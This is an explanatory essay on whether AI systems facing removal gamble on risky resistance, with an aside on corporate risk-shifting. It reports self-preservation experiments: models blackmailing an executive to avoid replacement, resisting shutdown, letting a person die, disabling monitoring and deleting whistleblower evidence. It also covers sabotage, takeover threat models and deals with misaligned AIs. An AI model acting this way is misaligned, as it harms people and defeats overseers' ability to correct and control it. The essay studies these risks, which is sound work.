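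These objections are strongest for the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind. A gamble for resurrection can be much smaller, such as an attempt to copy files before a routine replacement. That would set back few goals. A developer who retires a model because a better one is ready is also not warning it of danger.

His point about competing goals also applies to small gambles. Suppose disobeying a request lowers the agent's payoff by 20, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The agent that would get 1 by complying then needs a 21% chance of success instead of 1%, and the agent that would get 30 needs 50% instead of 30%. Even a moderate reluctance to disobey would rule out most long shots. An agent without that reluctance would still have the incentive, so the objection is mainly about how common such agents will be.

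Developers might also train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that rewarded agents in simple grid games for showing no preference between shorter and longer games, and for collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had. This would remove the reason for gambling, but Thorstad objects that the agents give up coins they could have collected by playing for longer. In real work, the loss could be large when a task is worth more time.

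### Why a short tenure is not enough

Redwood Research's article begins with an invented story about CoCo-Q, a misaligned model that an AI company is using in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power, and a more capable model, CoCo-R, will replace it by the end of the year. CoCo-Q never makes an attempt, because none of the security flaws it finds in its data centre offers a good enough chance of success to be worth the risk of getting caught. It does its assigned work most of the time and occasionally sabotages safety research in ways that are hard to notice. CoCo-R is also misaligned, and its deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover.

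The article is about models with no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Those odds would be enough for an agent with nothing to lose. But if success is worth 100 to CoCo-Q, quiet sabotage and the hope of a helpful successor are worth 5, and getting caught is worth 0, it needs a 5% chance of success. A short tenure leads to a gamble only if the agent has a real chance of success and little to gain by waiting quietly.

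A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the AI afford to wait*, considers an agent whose chance of success is rising. Suppose that chance is 10% now and would be 20% in a month, and that failure and removal are both worth nothing to the agent. It should wait if it is more likely than not to last the month with its goals intact, and otherwise act now. The post suggests that frequent retraining or replacement could therefore provoke attempts by weaker systems than people usually expect, and that these attempts would be easier to defeat. The agent would have less reason to hurry if retraining was likely to change its goals only slightly.

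One commenter on the post objects that an agent with poor odds has other options, such as admitting that its goals differ from other people's and seeking a compromise. Another doubts that the first systems able to attempt a takeover would reason well about whether to wait, and expects some to act too early and others too late. If so, an early attempt would be weak evidence of gambling for resurrection, because the agent might have misjudged its chances.

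## What experiments show about AI agents under threat of removal

An agent may resist shutdown without gambling for resurrection. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to vary the risk of shutdown and offer the agent a risky act that could leave it worse off. If resisting had a 50% chance of success and failure always led to shutdown, a gambler would resist when the risk of shutdown was otherwise 90%, but not when it was 10%. An agent that resists every threat would resist in both cases.

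None of the best-known experiments does all of this. They show that some models do harmful things when facing removal, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model accepts worse odds as removal comes closer.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive was about to wipe the agent and install a new model, and that he was having an affair. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to blackmail him.

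The experiments separated two kinds of pressure, conflicting goals and the threat of replacement. In some runs, the model had instructions to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was abandoning, and its replacement had the opposite goal. In others, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. A different test kept the conflict of goals but guaranteed that the company would not shut the model down. In that test, the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. The table gives the results for some of the models, each from 100 runs.

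| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Average of all 16 | 62% | 33% | 60% |

When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked documents, in a single run. The pressures therefore caused nearly all the misconduct.

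The blackmail is hardest to explain in cases where the only threat was replacement by a model with the same goals, because an agent that cares only about results has little reason to fight such a successor. In their written reasoning, some models doubted that the new model really shared their priorities. Others assumed that losing them would hurt the company, or called self-preservation critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of motives.

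Blackmail was almost twice as common when the successor's goals were opposed to the model's. The threshold formula predicts an increase, since such a successor makes complying worth less to the model. But those runs also gave the model a goal to defend, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

It can't identify gambling either. The wipe was certain unless the agent acted, and the researchers wrote the emails to suggest that honest persuasion would fail and that nobody else could step in. A failed attempt would apparently leave the agent no worse off than the wipe it already expected. C therefore equaled F, so the threshold was zero, and any agent with some reason to continue and no objection to blackmail should have tried it. The results don't show whether the same models would have held back if failure could have left them worse off.

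Some models were less likely to harm others to avoid replacement when the harm was greater. In a deliberately far-fetched version, a model could prevent its replacement by letting the executive die. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs, compared with its 79% rate of blackmail, and GPT-4.5 in 7%, compared with 67%. DeepSeek-R1 let the executive die in 94% of runs, which was higher than its 79% rate of blackmail. A decision-maker who cared only about staying in place would ignore the harm to the executive, so something else seems to have affected the choices of at least some of these models.

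### Self-preservation or an unfinished task?

Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted, meaning they went on to answer more questions, in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

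These models may have been trying to finish their task rather than protect themselves. Nobody had told them that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt the task. Bluedot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication project, summarises Palisade's finding as models bypassing shutdown to complete a task.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, tested this explanation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, which would lead to its own shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times.

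| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure exaggerates resistance because models that tried to hand in their answers early also counted as non-compliant. In the last two rows, the threat of a wipe made no difference once the priorities were clear, and the model accepted shutdown when it had nothing left to do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in both versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that confusion about conflicting instructions explains the resistance better than a survival drive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

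Palisade's clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than their own wording. Small changes in wording evidently have large effects, so the environment is poorly suited to measuring a weak motive.

A commenter on their article objects that a model might recognize that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. Obedience would then show that the order outweighed the model's reason to resist, not that it had no such reason. This matters for agents on long assignments, where instructions can't cover every conflict. But it also means that a clear order can rule out most long shots, as the reluctance to disobey does in Thorstad's argument.

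Persistence alone does not easily explain one of Palisade's results. According to TRT World, models resisted shutdown more often when the researchers told them that "you will never run again" afterwards. A model trying only to finish its maths problems should resist a temporary shutdown just as often, since that would also interrupt its work. The models may have been acting to preserve their future operation, or merely responding to the more dramatic wording. In either case, resistance was not a gamble at long odds, because it usually succeeded in Palisade's tests and had no stated penalty for failure.

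### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides a closer test because some of the simulated leaders were losing and running out of time. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won.

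Nine games had only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory would win. Payne scored each action from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike, but did not show the models the scores. The table's win counts exclude games between two copies of the same model.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
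|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. The median of its most aggressive action in each game rose from 175 to 900. It used nuclear weapons in about a sixth of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched the strike and won.

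A leader with nothing left to lose would reason the same way. Falling behind did not by itself make GPT-5.2 reckless, either, since restraint still had some value while there was time to recover. In one 40-turn game between two copies of the model, one side slowly lost ground throughout, and neither went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different stories. One warned that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and another that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Earlier rounds of the first-strike story offer partial evidence that the deadline mattered. Those rounds had no enforced deadline, and GPT-5.2 held back even though the instructions said that survival required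 striking first.

A deadline also gives a winning player a reason to escalate, because the opponent cannot retaliate against an attack on the last turn. To separate gambling from this effect, researchers would have to compare players who were ahead with players who were behind when the same number of turns remained.

Escalation was not clearly a bad bet, either. GPT-5.2 won three-quarters of its games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it won none of its games against other models, so its restraint in those games may have been the mistake. The rules rewarded aggression, and a side that was about to lose anyway had little to fear from a nuclear exchange. In the contest over minerals, the winner took everything, so a narrow defeat was as bad as a crushing one.

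None of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions in any game. This is less alarming than it looks, because a concession brought a player closer to defeat, earned nothing in return and did not offer a safe exit.

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level only when the simulation's random accidents made two of its attacks or threats more severe. A player who cared only about avoiding defeat would have had little reason to avoid all-out war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game, long before the deadline.

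### Betting more after a loss

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) measured how often six models wrote about winning back lost money during gambling tasks that carried no threat of removal. Five of the six did so more often when they could vary their bet size, and all six did so more often when the prompt included a goal. Right after a loss, some models made recovering their original stake the new target and used it to justify a much larger bet.

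Chasing losses resembles gambling for resurrection, but people may do it while they still have most of their money. If models have learned this habit from people, they might take bad risks after a setback even when they face no threat of removal. An experiment on gambling for resurrection would therefore need to vary past losses and the threat of removal separately.

The table compares the three main sets of experiments with what the theory needs.

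| Experiment | Threat varied in degree | Safe alternative | Extra cost of failure | More risk as removal nears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly replacement or none | No | None stated | Not tested |
| Palisade | Ordinary or permanent shutdown | Complying, with the task unfinished | None stated | More resistance, but at little risk |
| Payne | Deadline or none | Only concessions that led towards defeat | Little for a losing side | In one model of three |

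### Why the models may have behaved this way

Many models will do serious harm for an assigned goal even when their own survival is not at stake. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to monitor a fictional company's messages, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The executive then ordered them to delete messages from a whistleblower, including a plea for help after an apparent attack. The models complied in 105 of 160 runs.

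Comparing this with the blackmail results suggests that different models misbehave for different reasons. GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten of its runs and leaked documents in 99% of Anthropic's runs, but never blackmailed anyone merely to avoid replacement. It seems to do whatever its assigned goal requires. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to delete the evidence every time and seldom leaked documents, yet it blackmailed someone in a quarter of the runs where replacement was the only pressure. Obedience to an assigned goal explains this blackmail much less well than it explains GPT-4.1's behavior.

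Even those runs may have contained a hint of a goal. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a commentator's report of a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the instructions, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o1 was similarly sensitive to its instructions. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when it had a strongly worded goal, and in under 1% without one.

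Palisade's researchers suggested that rewarding a model for correct answers in maths and coding may make it more generally persistent, teaching it to get around anything that stands between it and the answer, including instructions. This would explain why a model resists during a task but complies afterwards. It doesn't easily explain blackmail by a model that has no assigned goal.

Models might also be imitating stories. An email about an affair next to one about a shutdown strongly suggests a blackmail plot, and Anthropic warns that its models may have been inclined to use every detail they were given. Payne based the rival leaders loosely on the early Cold War, a period strategists have written about at length. The role a model is given seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but tried to get help for the whistleblower in all ten of Rivasseau's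 runs. Still, different models behaved very differently in the same Cold War story, so the story can't be the whole explanation.

Suspecting a test can make an AI agent more or less likely to resist removal. In Palisade's environment it may have encouraged resistance, because Gemini often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. It did so in 89% of the runs in which it was instructed to allow shutdown but did not comply at once.

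In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test. This belief may not explain the whole difference, since a model already inclined towards blackmail might also be more likely to call the situation real.

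Asking Claude Opus 4 whether the situation was real or a test also changed its behaviour. It called the situation real in only 21.4% of 500 runs and a test in 64.8%. Even if it had used blackmail in every run where it did not decide, its overall blackmail rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% when it was not asked.

### How newer models behave

The blackmail rates from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Chin reports that Anthropic cut blackmail in its test from 65% to 19% by retraining Claude on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. This drop is some evidence that stories influence how models respond to a threat, although the training also included the examples of safety principles.

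Newer tests have found other misconduct, including secretly tampering with code and helping users commit fraud. Chin thinks the motive is still to avoid removal. That could be true of some of it, but helping a user commit fraud does nothing to keep a model running.

A score near zero on a famous test is also weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025, because a newer model may recognise the scenario. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on more than 1,000 new scenarios covering deception, evasion of control and manipulation of successor systems, among other risks. They detected risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better than older ones, and they think this may be partly because newer models are better at recognising tests.

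Anthropic knew of no comparable blackmail or sabotage in real use when it published its study in June 2025. Agents did far less unsupervised work then than they do now, so the lack of known cases then is weak evidence about today's agents.

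## Would offering AI systems a safe exit make them less likely to gamble?

An AI agent that expects deletion or retraining whatever it does has nothing to lose by resisting. Developers could change this by promising it something of value that it would receive only if it cooperated. In the threshold formula, the promise raises C, the value of not gambling, as an offer of exile does for a leader who is losing a war.

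### A deal with a model that will soon be obsolete

Redwood Research proposes such deals with misaligned models like CoCo-Q, which quietly commits sabotage in a story Redwood invented. The developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests. In return, the model would stop its sabotage, demonstrate how it had misbehaved, and reveal any security flaws it had found.

The model could spend some of the money once the developer had checked part of its work. Most would stay invested until better tools could show whether the model had kept the deal. The model might then pay for computing time to reflect on its goals, or support a cause it cared about, as long as the spending did no harm.

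CoCo-Q has poor alternatives. To gain much influence after its replacement, it needs a successor that both takes power and wants to help it. It could try to pass its goals on by interfering with the successor's training, but it would have to do this in secret, and its developer failed to instill the goals it wanted even when working openly. CoCo-Q could also hope for a reward from a grateful successor, but it can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas people can make it an offer now.

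In the earlier example, success was worth 100 to CoCo-Q, quiet sabotage 5 and getting caught 0. Suppose a deal would be worth 20 if the developer kept its promise and 0 if it didn't. CoCo-Q should accept if it thinks the developer is more than 25% likely to keep its promise. A model with a 30% chance of seizing power should refuse the same deal even if it trusted the developer completely.

### Why ten cents a day might be enough

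A capable model could require a very large share of resources to cooperate. If it has an even chance of seizing everything, and always values twice the resources twice as much, it will cooperate only if offered more than half of everything. Few developers could credibly promise that much, and a model that received it might soon be able to take the rest.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. In the main example, the value to the AI of having w dollars is

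u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This curve is concave: it rises steeply at first, then flattens out, and it never goes above 1.

| What the AI has | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| $40 | 0.330 |
| $70 | 0.503 |
| $100 | 0.632 |
| $394 | 0.981 |
| The whole universe | 1 |

This AI would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, which has an expected utility of 0.316. It would also prefer a certain $70 to a 50% chance of getting the whole universe, which has an expected utility of only 0.5.

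In practice the AI can't be certain of getting paid. Suppose it puts the chance of payment at 51% and the chance of a successful rebellion at 50%, and failure would leave it with nothing. An offer of $394 is then just enough. On a scale where a successful rebellion is worth 1 and failure 0, the AI values $394 at 0.981, and 51% of that is slightly more than 0.5. The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future wages, which comes to about ten cents a day if it discounts future payments by 10% a year. For an AI that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, this is about 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models' output.

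Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more than this, partly in case they have misjudged the AI and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally. But the amount matters less than whether the AI trusts that it will be paid. If the AI put the chance of payment at 90%, $82 would be enough, but at 49% no sum would be, since even unlimited wealth is worth only 1 to it. An AI that is nearly certain of winning would therefore rebel whatever people offered, and the proposal is meant for the less powerful AIs that come before it.

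Risk aversion does not prevent gambling unless the AI also has something to lose. An unpaid AI that expects deletion gets 0 whether it complies or gambles and fails, so any chance of success above zero makes gambling worthwhile, however much the AI dislikes risk.

Too much risk aversion could also cause trouble, because the AI might prefer a theft almost certain to yield $10 to a 51% chance of $394. Much weaker risk aversion would still help. If it were 10,000 times weaker, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which may be less than a very capable AI's work is worth.

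Developers could also pay AIs to work honestly. Suppose that solving a safety problem would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as payment for solving it, while the risk-averse AI in the example would want about $2.

### Could an AI believe the offer?

Developers control nearly everything an AI reads. They can train it on false documents, or erase its memory of a conversation and try again. They also have reason to make fake offers, to test for hidden goals. They may retrain a model that confesses during a test instead of paying it. Even in a real negotiation, by default only the developer remembers what the model has revealed. Redwood Research suggests that developers promise compensation for this.

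An AI capable enough to be dangerous may also be good at recognising lies. If it does AI research, it will probably know how hard it is to plant false beliefs in a model, and it may realise that faking all the evidence for a small payment would cost more than paying. Developers can make small payments often enough to build a long record of keeping their word. Forethought also suggests public commitments, records that are hard to forge, and a communication channel that developers never use for fake offers, though they could still run tests elsewhere.

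Since an AI can't go to court, someone else would have to enforce the promise. The trustees of Redwood's proposed foundation would have a duty to represent the model, but the model would have to trust them more than it trusts the company. The law isn't designed for such a duty, so a lot would depend on choosing trustees who took it seriously. A company also can't bind future governments, so a promise of money the model can use soon is more believable than a promise of a share of the distant future.

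But early payment is risky for the developer. The developer can check a security flaw immediately, but may not know for years whether a piece of safety research was honest. It could delay payment until it knows, but it would then have to pay more. In Forethought's example, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633.

Money and computing power are the obvious things to offer an AI because they are useful for many goals, but they could also help it rebel. Thornley and MacAskill compare small payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals, who already command troops. The wine hardly makes a coup easier, but it may make the generals less interested in one. Developers would also vet what the AI bought. Such payments do little for an AI whose main goal is something people could not safely allow, such as running copies of itself without supervision.

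### What Anthropic has done for retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and keeping them makes it possible to run the model again. Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. One reason for these policies is that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

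In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a trial support page.

Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paying subscribers can still use it, according to xskill's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement. The commitment to preserve weights remains in force. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list that now includes Claude Fable 5.2, repeats it and adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again.

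Preserving a model makes its replacement less final, which might reduce resistance in models that react to the threat of never running again, as some seemed to in Palisade's tests. But an agent that wants to finish a task gains little from being stored.

The commitment also makes no exception for models that misbehave. If a model expects Anthropic to keep its weights even after a failed escape, preservation raises F as much as C, and a model with nothing else to lose still has a threshold of zero. Unconditional preservation may be right if models have interests that matter morally, but to deter a gamble, developers need to offer something a model would lose by rebelling. Continued use after retirement might qualify, since a company would be unlikely to offer it to a model that had tried to escape. Anthropic is also exploring ways for past models to pursue their own interests, which would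 be closer to the payments Redwood and Forethought have in mind.

### Would a paid AI simply wait?

A risk-averse AI that accepts payment today may rebel later, once its chance of success is higher than its trust in the developer. The payment would then only have delayed the attempt until a more dangerous time. A risk-neutral AI might try early and fail, which would give people a clear warning.

An invented example compares a risk-neutral AI with a risk-averse one. Suppose there is a 30% risk that some later AI will take over. The risk-neutral AI makes an early attempt with a 5% chance of success, and if it fails, people are alarmed and take precautions that halve the later risk. The total risk is about 19%. The risk-averse AI makes no early attempt, but confesses its real goals in return for payment. If the confession reduces the later risk by a third, the total risk is 20%.

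The result depends on how seriously people take each kind of evidence. They would probably find a failed takeover more alarming than a confession in a laboratory, but a developer might dismiss the takeover attempt as a malfunction. A confession would be easier to confirm, because developers could repeatedly give the AI money to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else. They could also pay the AI for safety research while it was waiting, which would leave them better prepared for its successors.

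### Can training produce the right attitude to risk?

Ordinary training already makes models somewhat cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest increased their risk aversion. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four leading models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued the smallest gambles at about 5% less than their average payoff, and gambles with an average payoff of $10 million at about 15% less.

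This is far too weak for Forethought's purpose. If the 15% discount also applied to an even chance of controlling the universe, the AI would still give up that chance only for more than 42% of the universe.

Developers can only afford to train AIs on small real gambles, so the risk aversion they teach has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked them about gambles with astronomically large stakes. The best methods raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose the safe option from about 2% to about 70%. That is a large improvement, but risk aversion would be a poor safeguard if a model still rebelled in nearly a third of cases.

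In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave like it. The two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the two Qwen models. But when questions came in unfamiliar formats, the best version of each Qwen model made the intended choice at least 90% of the time, compared with at most 57% for models trained on examples of good choices.

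As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer short-term rewards. This might make an AI less interested in a long plan to gain power, but it would also make a payment several years away less attractive.

A misaligned AI might pretend to be risk-averse during training. Forethought hopes that developers can teach risk aversion before an AI can deceive them, because risk aversion is simpler to teach than following instructions properly. Developers would also have more room for error, since many different goals and degrees of risk aversion would be safe enough. But they can't safely test the result by giving an AI a real opportunity to seize power. Training might also make an AI so cautious that it never accepted a deal.

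### Would payment reward threats?

Paying an AI not to rebel differs from paying a ransom in two ways. A misaligned AI could have reason to rebel even if nobody ever paid, whereas kidnappers take hostages because they expect payment. Forethought's wage would also go to every AI that did its job, so an AI would not earn more by seeming dangerous.

A special payment for confessing is harder to defend, because a model with no hidden goals might invent some to get the money. Redwood Research suggests paying only models that really were scheming and can help. This deals with false confessions, but a model that had schemed would still earn more than one that had been honest from the start.

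If a developer withdraws every model that accepts a deal and confesses, then keeps training until one refuses, it may end up with a model that is better at hiding its goals.

Criminals or other AIs could also make offers to an AI. Forethought argues that risk aversion protects against these offers as long as the AI trusts its developer more than it trusts them. In its example, the AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 from the developer over a 50% chance of the whole universe from someone else.

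### How this differs from exile

Exile, too, depends on a promise that the recipient can believe. Nigeria stopped protecting Charles Taylor and handed him over under foreign pressure, whereas a developer that owes an AI ten cents a day would gain almost nothing by refusing to pay. But Taylor knew who was making the promise and could find out how other exiles had fared, while an AI may have only the evidence its developer chooses to show it. Later models could also learn of a broken promise through their training data, much as other rulers learned what had happened to Taylor.

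Unlike mediators, developers can influence what the other side wants before making an offer. Nobody can train a dictator to value a quiet retirement almost as much as power. If developers can train AIs to be satisfied with little, they might be able to offer all of them a safe exit. Without that training, deals are most promising with models like CoCo-Q, which have little chance of seizing power on their own.

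## Do AI developers facing commercial failure take larger risks?

When a company is about to fail, its owners can be in the same position as a leader who expects to lose office. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains how debt can give owners a reason to gamble.

Suppose a firm has assets worth 80 and owes 100. If it is cautious, its creditors take the 80 and its owners get nothing. It could instead put everything into a gamble with a 20% chance of producing 200 and an 80% chance of producing 20.

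| | Caution | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Creditors | 80 | 100 | 20 | 36 |
| Whole firm | 80 | 200 | 20 | 56 |

The gamble makes the firm worth 24 less on average, but the owners expect to get 20 from it and nothing if the firm is cautious. Economists call this risk shifting, because the owners take most of the gains and the creditors bear most of the losses. It depends on limited liability, a form of truncated punishment in which owners can lose no more than they invested. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker with borrowed money and very little of one's own.

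Lenders who expect owners to gamble will charge more for their loans, so the owners pay for that risk in advance. This gives owners a reason to accept covenants, which are loan conditions that limit things like dividends and further borrowing. But covenants can't prevent every gamble. Jensen and Meckling argue that to protect themselves completely, lenders would almost have to manage the firm themselves.

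People outside the firm have no such protection. If a failed gamble also does 500 of damage to them, its average value to everyone combined falls from 56 to −344. The owners' average payoff is still 20, because a firm left with only 20 after the gamble fails cannot pay for the damage. A healthy firm has the same incentive when the possible harm is much larger than everything it owns, so an AI developer can give a catastrophe too little weight even when it is far from bankruptcy.

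### When troubled firms gamble and when they turn cautious

The best-known example of risk shifting is the collapse of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made home loans. When interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* reports that after a first wave of failures, policymakers let thrifts make riskier loans and hold less capital, and relaxed accounting rules, so that some insolvent thrifts counted as solvent. Many expanded into commercial property, and a larger wave of failures followed. By early 1992 the government had recognised losses of more than $125 billion, according to *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*.

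Shareholders owned some thrifts and depositors owned others. Insurance covered the deposits, so depositors had little to gain from a gamble, while shareholders could keep the profits. Sharma cites earlier research showing that shareholder-owned thrifts took more risk than depositor-owned ones, and that thrifts took more risk after converting to shareholder ownership.

After the government stopped rescuing failed thrifts in 1989, shareholder-owned thrifts moved towards safer assets compared with depositor-owned ones. Sharma estimates that the shareholder-owned thrifts would otherwise have lent $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Shareholders evidently respond to what failure would cost them, though this comparison covers thrifts in general, not just those close to failure.

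Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, studied thrifts in Texas, where a fall in oil prices and a change in tax law caused a property crash that wiped out the thrifts' current profits. Thrifts with little prospect of future profit tended to take more risk, while those with valuable prospects tended to take less. Gan also found that competition reduced future profits, which in the threshold formula are part of C, the value of not gambling.

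*Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud* (2009), a blog post, describes George Akerlof and Paul Romer's argument that the evidence on the thrifts fits looting better than gambling. Looters take money out of a firm and leave others with the losses, so they don't need its investments to succeed.

The subprime mortgage lender New Century provides more detailed evidence. In *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2012) used its internal records to study how it responded when rising interest rates reduced the value of its business in 2004. Interest-only loans grew from 2% to 20% of its new lending that year. Many of these borrowers would have to refinance when the interest-only period ended, which they could do only if house prices had risen. New Century made more of these loans in places where house prices moved with the value of its existing loans, so if prices fell there, it would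 be bankrupt anyway.

Landier and colleagues conclude that a firm can shift risk without being close to bankruptcy. A bad investment can appeal to shareholders if it pays off mainly when the firm survives. However, New Century also raised the share of profits it paid to shareholders from 6% to 95%. This change fits looting too, because shareholders who expected a collapse would want their money out whether or not they were also gambling.

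Other firms become more careful when they are in financial trouble. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 oil and gas companies, which can drill exploratory wells in new areas or develop known fields. About 26% of the exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of the wells in known fields. Companies spent a smaller share of their investment on exploration as their debts grew and in the years before a bankruptcy. Joshua Rauh's 2009 study of company pension funds found no general shift towards riskier investments as firms got into trouble.

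Lenders seem to explain much of the difference. The oil and gas companies cut risk most when they had bank loans, debts due soon and strict covenants. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found that moderately distressed firms made riskier and less valuable investments after a hurricane. Highly distressed firms did not, because they had broken covenants and their creditors had gained more control.

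Insured depositors had much less reason to watch how a thrift used their money than a bank has to watch a firm it lends to. A firm is therefore most likely to gamble when its owners have little future profit to protect and those who would bear the losses can't intervene. An AI developer's lenders might prevent a wasteful investment, but they have less reason to prevent a risk that falls mainly on the public.

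### Safety in a race between developers

A developer may also cut safety because a rival is ahead or close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of x − s builds its AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

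A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so when e is 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

If each of n teams knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 20%, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 80%. Weaker teams take more risk, but the most capable team always wins, so their recklessness leads to disaster only when every team is weak.

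If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, again capped at 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the laggard's safety level is then 1 − e times the leader's.

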